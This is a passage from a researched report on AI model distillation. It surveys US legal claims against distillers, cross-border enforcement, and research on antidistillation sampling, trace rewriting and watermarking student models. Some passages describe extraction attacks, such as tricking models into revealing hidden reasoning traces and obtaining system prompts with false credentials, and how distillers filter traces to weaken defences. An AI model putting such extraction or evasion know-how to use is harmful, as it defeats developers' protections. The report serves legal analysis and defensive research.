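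The closest thing to that experiment is DeepSeek's 2025 comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning alone, which showed that a small model can improve greatly by learning from a much stronger teacher. A frontier-sized model whose abilities are already close to its teacher's has less to gain.

Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into a new field. For example, American models are far ahead on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, so a Chinese developer could start by fine-tuning on their answers. The developer would then have to generate and filter more data and do a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns mainly from its own attempts. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and good open-weight models offer an alternative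 to Claude and GPT. Lambert has a stake in the question, since the Allen Institute also trains its models on other models' answers, but that work gives Lambert direct experience of how hard it is to use those answers well.

The public evidence supports describing distillation as one important factor better than it supports the agencies' description of it as the "critical core". Even the White House said in April that distilled models do not match the originals' full performance, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

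Dependence on distillation probably also varies between companies. *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026), an essay in the newsletter Interconnected, argues that independent companies distil because they are short of good data, while developers inside large technology groups can use data from the group's other businesses. Xu wrote it after visiting most of China's leading developers, including the three that Anthropic accused. The agencies' later accusation against Alibaba suggests that large groups distil too, but they may need it less. If so, cutting off access to American models would hurt Moonshot and MiniMax more than Alibaba.

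## Whether existing law forbids distillation

A developer that wants to stop unauthorized distillation can close accounts or sue. Existing American law gives it fairly strong claims against someone who got a model's answers by deception, but much weaker ones against someone who paid for the answers openly and then trained on them.

No court has ruled on whether existing law forbids distillation. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that no developer had yet gone to court to enforce its terms of use, and none appears to have sued over distillation between then and early December 2026. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese expert's complaint that Anthropic uses litigation to protect a monopoly, but the document it describes is a letter accusing Alibaba,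 not a lawsuit. The best guides are therefore cases about scraping (using software to collect data from websites) and about training AI on a rival's work.

*License to Distill*, a paper by the investment firm Variant, separates distillation into collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. Most of the promising legal claims concern collecting the answers. Variant wants smaller developers to be free to distil, but the paper also sets out the claims most likely to succeed against them.

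### Breach of contract

California law governs Anthropic's terms for most customers. To win a breach of contract case under that law, a company must show that a contract existed, that the company met its own obligations, that the defendant broke the contract, and that the breach caused the company a loss. The first three should be easy to show. Courts routinely enforce terms that customers accept by clicking a button, and Anthropic's terms forbid using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". A distiller who accepted those terms would have a stronger defense in challenging the ban itself than in denying the breach.

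The distiller's main defense against a contract claim is pre-emption. Under the federal Copyright Act, states cannot create rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. The distiller would argue that a contractual ban on training is really a ban on copying. It could argue this even if nobody owned a copyright in the model's answers, because the test depends on the kind of material and the kind of right, not on whether the copyright is valid. If the argument succeeded, the developer would lose its contract claim and have only a weak copyright claim left.

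Most courts reject the argument that copyright law preempts contract claims over copying, because a contract claim depends on a promise that the defendant made, while copyright binds everyone. But the federal appeals court in New York accepted it in 2022, in *ML Genius v. Google*. The website Genius said that Google had breached the site's terms by using its transcriptions of song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was equivalent to a copyright claim.

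In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco reached a similar result in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. X, formerly Twitter, had sued Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling them. X's terms forbade scraping but left ownership of the posts with the users who wrote them. The judge ruled that X could not use standard terms, imposed on everyone, to give itself a copyright owner's control over material it did not own. The case settled before any appeal. Many AI developers are in a similar position because they sign over to the customer any rights they have in their models' answers.

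Anthropic would also have to argue against a position it has taken in court. Reddit sued it for scraping posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, and Anthropic argued that copyright law pre-empted Reddit's claims. In March 2026 a federal judge rejected that argument, but only for the purpose of deciding which court should hear the case, and sent the case back to a California state court. Anthropic has raised the argument again there.

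A paid API contract is harder to pre-empt than the terms of a free website, because each side gives something of value. A negotiated contract is even harder to pre-empt, as the judge in the X case said. Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed its database to Alexi under one such contract, and says Alexi used the data to train and run a competing AI product. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a licence that limited the data to a stated purpose and forbade Alexi to distribute it. Fastcase sued in November 2025, and Alexi's chief executive denies any wrongdoing, according to Practice Source's *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement*.

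A distiller could also invoke antitrust law, since the developer sells its product on the condition that buyers not use it to compete. In 2024, the court in *Crowder v. LinkedIn* allowed a complaint about a similar condition on access to LinkedIn's API to go forward. But the distiller would have to show harm to competition as a whole, which is difficult when customers can choose among several closed models and download others for free.

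Even after defeating these defences, the developer would have to prove a loss, and the distiller has paid the normal price for every answer. To recover more, the developer might try to show that it lost customers to the student model. But it would have to separate the effect of distillation from everything else that made the student good, and nobody has managed to measure that effect.

Terms about access avoid some of these problems. Anthropic requires accurate account information and forbids customers to share login details, resell access or bypass its protections. These rules concern conduct rather than copying, so they are more likely to survive a pre-emption defence. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint about fraudulent accounts, which falls under these terms. But a claim under them must show a loss from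 the improper access itself. X claimed that scraping had strained its servers, but the judge found this too vague.

A court could award compensation for a proven loss, and could order the distiller to stop if money would not be an adequate remedy. California does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone.

### Copyright

A copyright claim would be more useful than a contract claim because it can be brought against people who never agreed to the developer's terms. The developer would have to show that it owned a valid copyright, which it probably could not do, and that the distiller copied protected material.

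American copyright requires a human author, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine cannot be one. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, because the user describes what they want but doesn't control how the machine produces it. If a human did contribute enough to an answer to count as its author, that human would more likely be the person who wrote the prompt, who in distillation is usually the distiller, than the model's developer.

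The developers' terms also weaken their claim. OpenAI assigns the user all its rights, "if any", in the output. Anthropic does the same only for users who comply with its terms, so a distiller who broke them might not receive the rights. This matters only if Anthropic has any rights to assign.

The developer could instead claim copyright in the weights and argue that the answers derive from them. Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights qualify either, because a largely automated process sets them and copyright does not protect the functional parts of a machine. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, whom Variant cites, make a credible contrary argument that the people who program and train a machine are sometimes involved closely enough in its output to count as authors. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, takes the more common position that learning from Claude or GPT may not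 infringe copyright.

If a court did recognize a copyright, the distiller would plead fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

The closest decided case is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court decisions. Ross, a start-up, wanted to build an AI search engine for lawyers. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each of which paired a question with four to six passages from court decisions and rated how well each passage answered it. The contractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and most of the passages rated "great" were the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's AI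 was therefore learning from how a rival had matched questions to answers, much as a student model does.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters. Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the headnotes showed "a creative spark" and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose while aiming to compete directly. Ross asked for an extension until 3 November to seek a rehearing by the full court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Ross has since argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear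 the case.

Commentators disagree about the ruling. Madigan (2026) welcomes its implications for other AI cases in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, Authors Alliance (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's AI did not generate text, that headnotes involve little creativity, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI compete with the copyright owners suing them.

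The last of these differences would hurt a distiller, whose student model may do the same work for the same customers as its teacher. But *Ross* does not help the developer show that it owns a copyright, because human editors, not a model, wrote the headnotes in that case.

A developer that defeats a distiller's fair use defense could also weaken its own defense in other cases. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) counts more than 100 pending copyright suits over generative AI, and developers rely on fair use in many of them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic persuaded a judge that training on books was fair use, then paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated copies.

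A court that found infringement could award damages, forbid further copying and order the destruction of infringing copies. Such an order could clearly cover the stored answers. Whether it could also cover the student's weights would depend on whether a model counts as a copy of its training data, and the few courts that have considered this disagree. In November 2025 a German court ruled that it does, in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized, while a British court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not.

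The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) also forbids breaking the technical locks that protect copyrighted works. A developer would have trouble using this ban against distillers, again because there may be no copyrighted work behind the lock. The type of deception matters too. One court held that using a password issued to someone else did not break a lock, while another thought that getting past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, probably did.

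### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law does not require an author. AI companies have turned to it partly because other intellectual property law protects their technology poorly, according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

To win a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the developer must show that it has information that is valuable because it is secret, and that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret. It must also show that the defendant acquired the information by improper means, or used it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone else had acquired it that way. Weights and unpublished training methods can easily qualify as secrets, but a single answer sold to a member of the public does not.

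A large collection of a model's answers might be a trade secret even if each answer alone is not. The best authority for this is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife had a database of life insurance premiums and let the public look up individual quotes for free. A competitor used a bot to take more than 43 million quotes, covering every combination of customer details in two postal areas. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, held that the database could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, and that taking so many quotes with a bot could be improper even though anyone was free to look them up by hand. In 2024 it upheld a judgment for Compulife on the trade secret claim.

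The comparison with distillation is imperfect, though, because a model's answers are not parts of its weights. Compulife's quotes were parts of the secret database, so anyone with enough of them had a copy of it. A student trained on ten million answers can behave like the teacher, but its weights will be different, often in a network of another size. The developer would have to persuade a court that the answers stand in for the secrets behind them, and Variant notes that no court has accepted this. The 2016 attacks on simple prediction models would fit the law better, because those models' answers did reveal their weights.

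Raw reasoning traces are a stronger candidate for trade secret protection, because developers deliberately hide them. Someone who tricks a model into revealing its traces takes text the developer never meant to sell. The pending case *OpenEvidence v. Doximity* raises a similar question about system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, alleges that Doximity, a competitor, used false professional credentials to extract its system prompts.

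Whether the distiller lied also matters. The Act defines "improper means" to include misrepresentation but excludes reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. An honest customer who studies a model's answers therefore has a good defence, but a distiller that opened thousands of accounts under false names does not.

A court could order the distiller to stop using the secret and to compensate the developer for its losses and any further unjust gain the distiller made. If the conduct was wilful and malicious, the court could award additional damages of up to twice that amount.

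Some trade-secret theft is also a crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The maximum prison sentence is 10 years for commercial theft and 15 years for theft meant to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts covering both offences, according to Mahmood. Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology. In a distillation case, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that answers Google or Anthropic had sold to customers contained a trade secret. For the more serious charge, the prosecutor would also have to prove that the distiller intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

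### Computer-fraud law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, prohibits obtaining information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. How a person later uses the information does not affect whether they had authorization or exceeded it.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had searched a police database for a licence plate in exchange for money. The court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse parts they are allowed to enter. By that reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a model on the answers has broken a contract but has probably not violated the Act.

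*hiQ v. LinkedIn* concerned pages that anyone could see without logging in. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that scraping such pages was probably not access "without authorization", even though LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop. The ruling is less useful to a distiller, because an API requires an account. On the contract claim, a judge found later that year that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms by scraping and by using fake accounts, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

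The hard case is a distiller that opens an account under a false name, pays for access and stays within the usage limits. The developer granted access, but only because of the lie, and *Van Buren* left open whether breaking a written rule can make access unauthorized when there is no technical barrier.

The computer-fraud claim is much stronger if the developer closes the distiller's account and tells it not to return, and the distiller then opens another account under a new name. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it.

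The developer would still need evidence that the same company was behind the old and new accounts. It can strengthen its case by sending the suspected company a formal warning, because the company could not then claim that it did not know its permission had ended.

A private plaintiff usually also has to prove a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. At $150 an hour, 34 hours of an investigator's time would be enough. But courts disagree about whether investigation costs count when the computers weren't damaged, and some plaintiffs in scraping cases have proved unauthorized access but failed to prove the loss. A successful plaintiff can get compensation and an order to stop. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the same Act, though in 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging people merely for breaking a website's terms.

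### Developers that trained on other people's work

AI developers took much of their training data from the web without asking permission, and now forbid others to train on their models' answers. Henderson and Lemley think this is a good reason to be wary of enforcing such terms. They argue that the terms restrict competition, and that enforcing them would give developers something close to copyright in material that copyright law does not protect. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, was blunter, telling Chen and Zhang that Anthropic's accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

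One reply is that the two kinds of training affect the original's market differently. Variant favours distillation but acknowledges that a distilled model can replace its teacher in a way that a chatbot does not replace the books it was trained on. *Ross* suggests another reply, since the court protected what Thomson Reuters's editors had added in their headnotes even though the headnotes were built on court decisions that nobody owns.

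These replies are only partly convincing. News organizations argue that chatbots do replace their articles, and *Ross* protected human writing, which a model's answers are not. Reddit accuses Anthropic of bypassing technical safeguards and breaking access rules, and Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies of much the same. A developer's own scraping would not automatically defeat its claims against a distiller. But AI developers can't easily claim that training on other people's material is wrong in itself, so the objection is much stronger against a ban on training than against a rule against customers using false identities.

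### A lab that buys answers from a reseller

Suppose a lab in Shenzhen pays a reseller in Singapore $200,000 for two million answers from an American model. The lab writes the prompts. The reseller opens 500 accounts under false names, pays the normal API price and replaces any accounts the developer closes. The lab, which has never had its own account, trains a student model on the answers and publishes the weights.

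| Claim | Against the reseller | Against the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Strong: it accepted the terms, lied about its identity and resold access, though the developer must prove a loss | Weak: it never accepted the terms |
| Copyright | Weak: the answers probably have no copyright | Weak for the same reason, though no contract is needed |
| Trade secrets | Uncertain: the false names help, but the answers may contain no secret | Uncertain: the developer must also show what the lab knew |
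| Computer fraud | Strong for accounts opened after a clear ban, if the developer can prove enough loss | Depends on proof that the lab took part in the unauthorized access |

The developer's best approach would be to show that the reseller was working for the lab rather than selling to it at arm's length. The prompts help show this, because the reseller was collecting what the lab had ordered. Messages in which the lab asked for replacements for banned accounts would be much stronger evidence. The developer could then argue that the lab was responsible for the reseller's conduct, or that it knowingly caused the reseller to break its contract. Thomson Reuters made the second claim against Ross, which had also obtained its training material through a contractor. By the time of the appeal, Ross no longer disputed that it was responsible for the contractor's copying.

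Suspicion about what the lab knew would not be enough to support a trade secret claim. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken with them. A judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

If the lab had instead downloaded conversations that ordinary users had posted online, as Gudibande and colleagues did, all four claims would probably fail, because the lab would have used only published text, agreed to no terms and accessed no computer without permission.

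### Suing a company abroad

An American court also needs authority over the lab. A customer who accepts terms that name a court has usually agreed to appear there. Without a contract, the developer must show that the lab directed its conduct at the United States. Sending prompts through a reseller to an American company's service may be enough, but buying a finished dataset in Singapore may not.

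The developer must then formally deliver the lawsuit to the lab. China does not accept delivery by post under the international convention on serving court papers abroad, so requests normally go through its justice ministry and can take many months. If the lab ignores the case, the court can rule against it in its absence, but the developer still has to collect any money awarded.

A U.S. judgment is easiest to enforce when the defendant has property in the United States. Alibaba has business there, but a smaller lab may have nothing for a court to seize. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Since 2017, Chinese courts have enforced some American money judgments on the basis of reciprocity, but they can refuse on public-interest grounds. An American order to destroy a Chinese company's model would face much greater resistance.

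American trade-secret law can reach sales made abroad, as *Motorola v. Hytera* shows. Hytera, a Shenzhen company that makes two-way radios, hired engineers from Motorola who brought confidential files and source code with them. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld damages on Hytera's worldwide sales because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. Offering a distilled model to American customers might create a similar connection to the United States. But the award was harder to collect because Hytera's American subsidiaries had filed for bankruptcy a few months after the jury's 2020 verdict.

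The US International Trade Commission can block imports made with stolen trade secrets, even if the theft took place in China. This power covers physical goods, such as the railway wheels in a 2011 case. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that it does not cover files sent electronically, so it would not cover model weights sent that way.

A developer could also sue in China. Its unfair-competition law, as revised in 2025, forbids businesses from obtaining another company's data by fraud or by bypassing technical protections, a description that fits the use of fake accounts well. In 2025 a Beijing court also ruled for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, against a competitor that had copied the structure and weights of a Douyin model. An American developer would still have to persuade a Chinese court to apply these rules against a leading Chinese AI company.

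Variant therefore expects American developers to win judgments against Chinese labs but rarely be able to enforce them. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's countermeasures will stop the labs either, because the technology is so valuable to them. American companies that download and build on the resulting models are easier to sue, but they usually have had no contact with the original teacher model's servers and have not promised its owner anything about the use of its answers.

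## Research on making answers hard to learn from, or copying detectable

A developer that sues a distiller has to prove that its model's answers were used to train the student model. Some researchers try to provide that proof by putting a hidden statistical mark in a model's answers and looking for it in the suspected student. Others try to prevent copying by changing the answers so that people can still use them but a student learns little from them. Both approaches work in small experiments, but in most of these a stronger effect comes with worse answers for paying customers.

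### Choosing words that make a student worse

The idea of spoiling a model's outputs as training data goes back to the "nasty teacher" of *Undistillable* (2021). This classifier was trained to keep choosing the correct class while making its probabilities for the wrong classes as different as possible from those of a normal network. In Hinton and colleagues' example, it would still recognize the BMW but might rate "carrot" as more likely than "garbage truck". A student trained to match those probabilities would learn false resemblances between classes.

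API customers now receive text and usually no probabilities, so a defence has to work through the choice of words. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this. The developer can't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small stand-in called the proxy student. Ideally, the developer would take every possible next token, train the proxy on that token for one tiny step, and measure whether the proxy got worse at a set of test problems. The teacher would then favour the tokens that did the most harm. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would take 100,000 experiments for each token of the answer.

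A mathematical shortcut avoids this. Let ℓ be the proxy's loss on the test problems and g its gradient, the direction in which a change to the proxy's weights makes it worse fastest. For a tiny training step, the harm done by a token is the inner product of g with the gradient of that token's log-probability. The same inner product also gives the rate at which the token's log-probability rises when the proxy's weights move along g. So the developer computes g once, saves a second copy of the proxy shifted slightly in that direction, and compares the two copies:

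$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\,\theta_P+\epsilon g) - \log p(x;\,\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

Here x is a possible next token, θ_P stands for the proxy's weights and ε is a small number. A token scores highly if a slightly worse student would be more likely to write it. The teacher then draws its next token with probability

$$P(x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

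where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. An invented example with τ = 1 shows the effect of λ:

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Δ̂ | With λ = 1 | With λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 60% | −0.5 | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| thus | 39% | 0.5 | 62.2% | 75.6% |
| banana | 1% | 1.0 | 2.6% | 23.6% |

The teacher mostly swaps one sensible word for another at the lower strength, but writes nonsense about a quarter of the time at the higher strength.

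Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight distilled model as the teacher, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model as the proxy and a 3-billion-weight Llama model as the student. They compared it with raising the temperature, which makes a model's text more random and so less useful for training. Raising the temperature enough to push the student below its accuracy before distillation cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. When antidistillation sampling was used to do the same, the teacher still scored 70%.

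Even so, the 70% accuracy figure overstates how useful the text would be to a customer who reads the reasoning to check the answer. In one sample from a setting with about that accuracy, the teacher repeated the word "fiber" and declined to help with a problem about a painter's sales, then solved it correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cases, including reasoning that switched languages partway through.

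### Retraining the teacher or rewriting its traces

Antidistillation sampling is also slow, because both copies of the proxy have to run for every token. Dao and colleagues found that a batch of answers took 89.2 seconds instead of 25.8 and needed almost twice the peak memory. Part of the delay came from the defended teacher generating nearly twice as many tokens.

Two later methods rely on training done in advance. DOGe, from 2025, retrains the teacher's final layer so that its outputs are harder to learn from. Dao and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that corrects its scores. This training temporarily updates the proxy to make it worse at predicting the teacher's text. The adapter learns to move the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened proxy, but only among tokens to which the proxy assigns high probability, and mainly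 where its predictions are uncertain. Other terms in the training objective keep the teacher close to its original behaviour, and the balance between the two goals adjusts automatically so that neither cancels the other. Afterwards the developer can strengthen or weaken the correction without retraining. A batch takes 31.5 seconds with this method.

The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, at four strengths. Each figure is a percentage of problems solved.

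| Strength | Antidistillation sampling: teacher | Its student | Adapter: teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 89.7 | 61.0 | 89.7 | 55.5 |
| Second | 84.0 | 55.7 | 83.5 | 50.8 |
| Third | 78.9 | 50.4 | 79.2 | 47.3 |
| Strongest | 64.8 | 38.6 | 65.1 | 34.2 |

At about the same teacher accuracy, a student trained on the adapter's output scores 3 to 6 points lower than one trained on output from antidistillation sampling. But moving from the mildest to the strongest setting of either method lowers the teacher's score by about 25 points and the student's by only 21 or 22. A company that sells accurate answers could hardly use anything beyond the mildest setting. Dao and colleagues also checked 50 traces from each method for valid reasoning, and 36 of the adapter's passed, compared with 31 from antidistillation sampling. That difference could easily be chance, and some of the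 faults may have come from the teacher rather than from either method.

Another approach leaves the teacher model's writing process unchanged and edits the reasoning trace before the customer sees it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) targets "self-talk", remarks such as "hmm, let me check that", which carry little reasoning but are hard for a student model to predict. The method removes them and puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. A reader loses almost nothing, but Ma, Yeoh and colleagues say in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) that the protection is limited.

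Ma and colleagues had a second language model rewrite each trace, instructing it to keep the answer correct but make the text worse for training. To find a good instruction, they had another model propose candidates and scored each one by how much it lowered the performance of a group of proxy student models. With the best instruction, students solved fewer than 20% of the problems on both GSM8K and a harder competition set, a reduction of up to 61.3%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on the competition set.

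The teacher improved because the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss, corrected its mistakes. The rewriter had 120 billion weights and the teacher had 7 billion. A developer protecting its best model could not count on the same improvement, because it has no stronger model to do the rewriting. It would also have to pay for generating each trace twice.

Other work in 2026 tried to make the changes smaller or easier to produce. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of a trace, so that the rest stays coherent and the defence is harder to notice. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style of the traces, and reports that a student model's accuracy stayed low even after a program paraphrased them.

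### Distillers who respond to the defence

Most of these results assume a distiller who collects the traces and trains on them without suspecting a defence. *DistillGuard* (2026), which compared several kinds of defence under that assumption, describes its figures as upper bounds on the protection. *The Distillation Game* (2026) let the students adapt to the defence, and their accuracy was roughly 50% higher than in the ordinary tests. Dao and colleagues found that filtering the traces before training raised the student's score from 34.2% to 44.6% at the adapter's strongest setting but made little difference at the mildest.

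The methods are hard to compare because the papers differ in their assumptions about what the distiller knows and can do. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* identifies this lack of a shared threat model as a general weakness of the field.

These methods may also have little left to protect, because they alter reasoning traces, which most commercial developers already hide or summarize. Savani and colleagues point out that the threat of distillation gives developers a reason to hide traces, so a reliable defence might let customers see them in full again. It would do less to protect final answers. A program has to run and a proof has to be complete, which leaves little room to make them harder to learn from without giving the customer a worse answer.

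### How a watermark passes to the student

A hidden mark needs to change the text much less. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the watermark that is the usual starting point. Before each token is chosen, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to pick a random part of the vocabulary, the "green list", and adds a fixed bonus to the score of every token on it. The list changes with each token, so a reader notices no pattern. Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If each list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, about 25% of the tokens in ordinary text will be green, and the share in marked text will be noticeably higher.

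The bonus can cause mistakes. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, "Canberra" had a score of 6 and "Sydney" a score of 3. If only "Sydney" is on the green list and the bonus is 3, the two become equally likely.

A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the same preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed how to detect it. The researchers had a watermarked Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures in which this text made up between 0% and 100% of the data.

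Running the ordinary watermark test on the student's writing works poorly. Each green list belongs to a particular sequence of preceding tokens, so the student has learned a preference only after sequences that appeared in its training. Sander and colleagues therefore feed marked text from the teacher into the student and record which token the student predicts at each point. This recreates the situations in which the preference should show. They then count how many of the N predictions are green. If the student never trained on marked text, the count S follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value for an observed count s is

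$$p = P(S \ge s) = \sum_{i=s}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\gamma^{i}(1-\gamma)^{N-i}$$

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. The p-value is the probability that an innocent model would produce at least this many green tokens by chance.

The test has to skip repeated sequences and any that the student could have copied from marked text in its input. When the researchers left out these precautions and had access only to the models' answers, models that had not been trained on marked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would have looked like overwhelming evidence of copying.

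With the precautions in place, the share of marked training data needed for a clear result depended on what the teacher's owner knew:

| Access to the student | Owner knows which answers the distiller received | Owner does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% is enough (p below 10⁻³⁰) | 5% is enough (p below 10⁻⁵) |
| Written answers only | 1% is enough (p below 10⁻¹⁰) | About 10% |

The test therefore works best on open-weight students, which include many of the Chinese models in dispute. Detection is stronger still if the owner has traced the distiller's accounts and kept the answers it sent them. A second round of fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the evidence but did not remove it, raising the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *TextSeal* (2026) later found that three other watermarks, including Google's SynthID, also passed to a student trained on reasoning traces.

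### A worked example

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simpler formula that never makes the evidence look stronger than it is:

$$p \le e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

Here n is the number of distinct predictions tested and g is the share of them that are green.

Suppose a developer's green lists cover half the vocabulary, and it decides to accuse a company only if the false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000. It tests a suspected student on 50,000 predictions. An innocent model should give about 25,000 green tokens, and this one gives 25,500, or 51%. The formula gives

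$$p \le e^{-2 \times 50{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = e^{-10} \approx 0.000045$$

or about 1 in 22,000, so the student fails the test. (The exact binomial calculation gives about 1 in 250,000.) With 10,000 predictions and the same 51%, the formula would give 0.135, which proves nothing.

If the developer can see only the student's answers, it has to collect enough text from them. Sander and colleagues could use about 40% of the tokens they generated. At that rate, 50,000 usable tokens would take about 1,250 answers of 100 tokens each.

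The strict threshold matters because a developer may test many models. If it tested 200 models that were not copied from its own, a false-positive rate of 1% would lead it to wrongly flag two of them on average. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one is about 2%.

Mixing in unmarked data makes detection much harder, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the excess of green predictions over 50%. If 51% of a student's predictions are green, the developer needs about 46,000 predictions to cross the threshold. If unmarked data cut the excess to a tenth, leaving 50.1% green, the developer would need 4.6 million.

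A positive result shows that marked text was in the student's training data, but not how it got there. DeepSeek has said that web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and if a developer watermarked every customer's answers, the marked text would spread across the web in the same way. The developer could narrow down the source by using a separate watermark key for accounts it already suspects.

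### Stronger marks

Xu and colleagues improved the watermark by borrowing the proxy student from antidistillation sampling. The ordinary method gives every green token the same bonus, including tokens that a student would almost never write. Theirs makes the bonus depend on the proxy's own probabilities:

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \in G] - L), \qquad L = \sum_{j \in G} q_j$$

where q_t is the proxy's probability for token t and G is the green list, so L is the probability that the proxy's next token is green. The term in brackets is positive for green tokens and negative for the rest. Multiplying by q_t concentrates the effect on tokens that the student is likely to learn.

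In their hardest test, the proxy and the student came from different model families and the researchers could see only the student's answers. They trained 100 students on marked text and 100 on unmarked text. At a threshold that flagged none of the unmarked students, the new method caught 55% of the students trained on marked text and the ordinary green list caught 24%. With only 100 unmarked students, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. The marks also made the teacher less accurate. It solved only 67% of the grade-school problems with the new method and 66% with the old one. Ma and colleagues measured 89% for the same model without any marks, on a slightly different version of the test.

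Sander and colleagues' much weaker bonus left the students' benchmark scores almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that most customers would get unmarked answers. But the student would then train on a mix of marked and unmarked data, and in their tests the signal weakened as the marked share fell.

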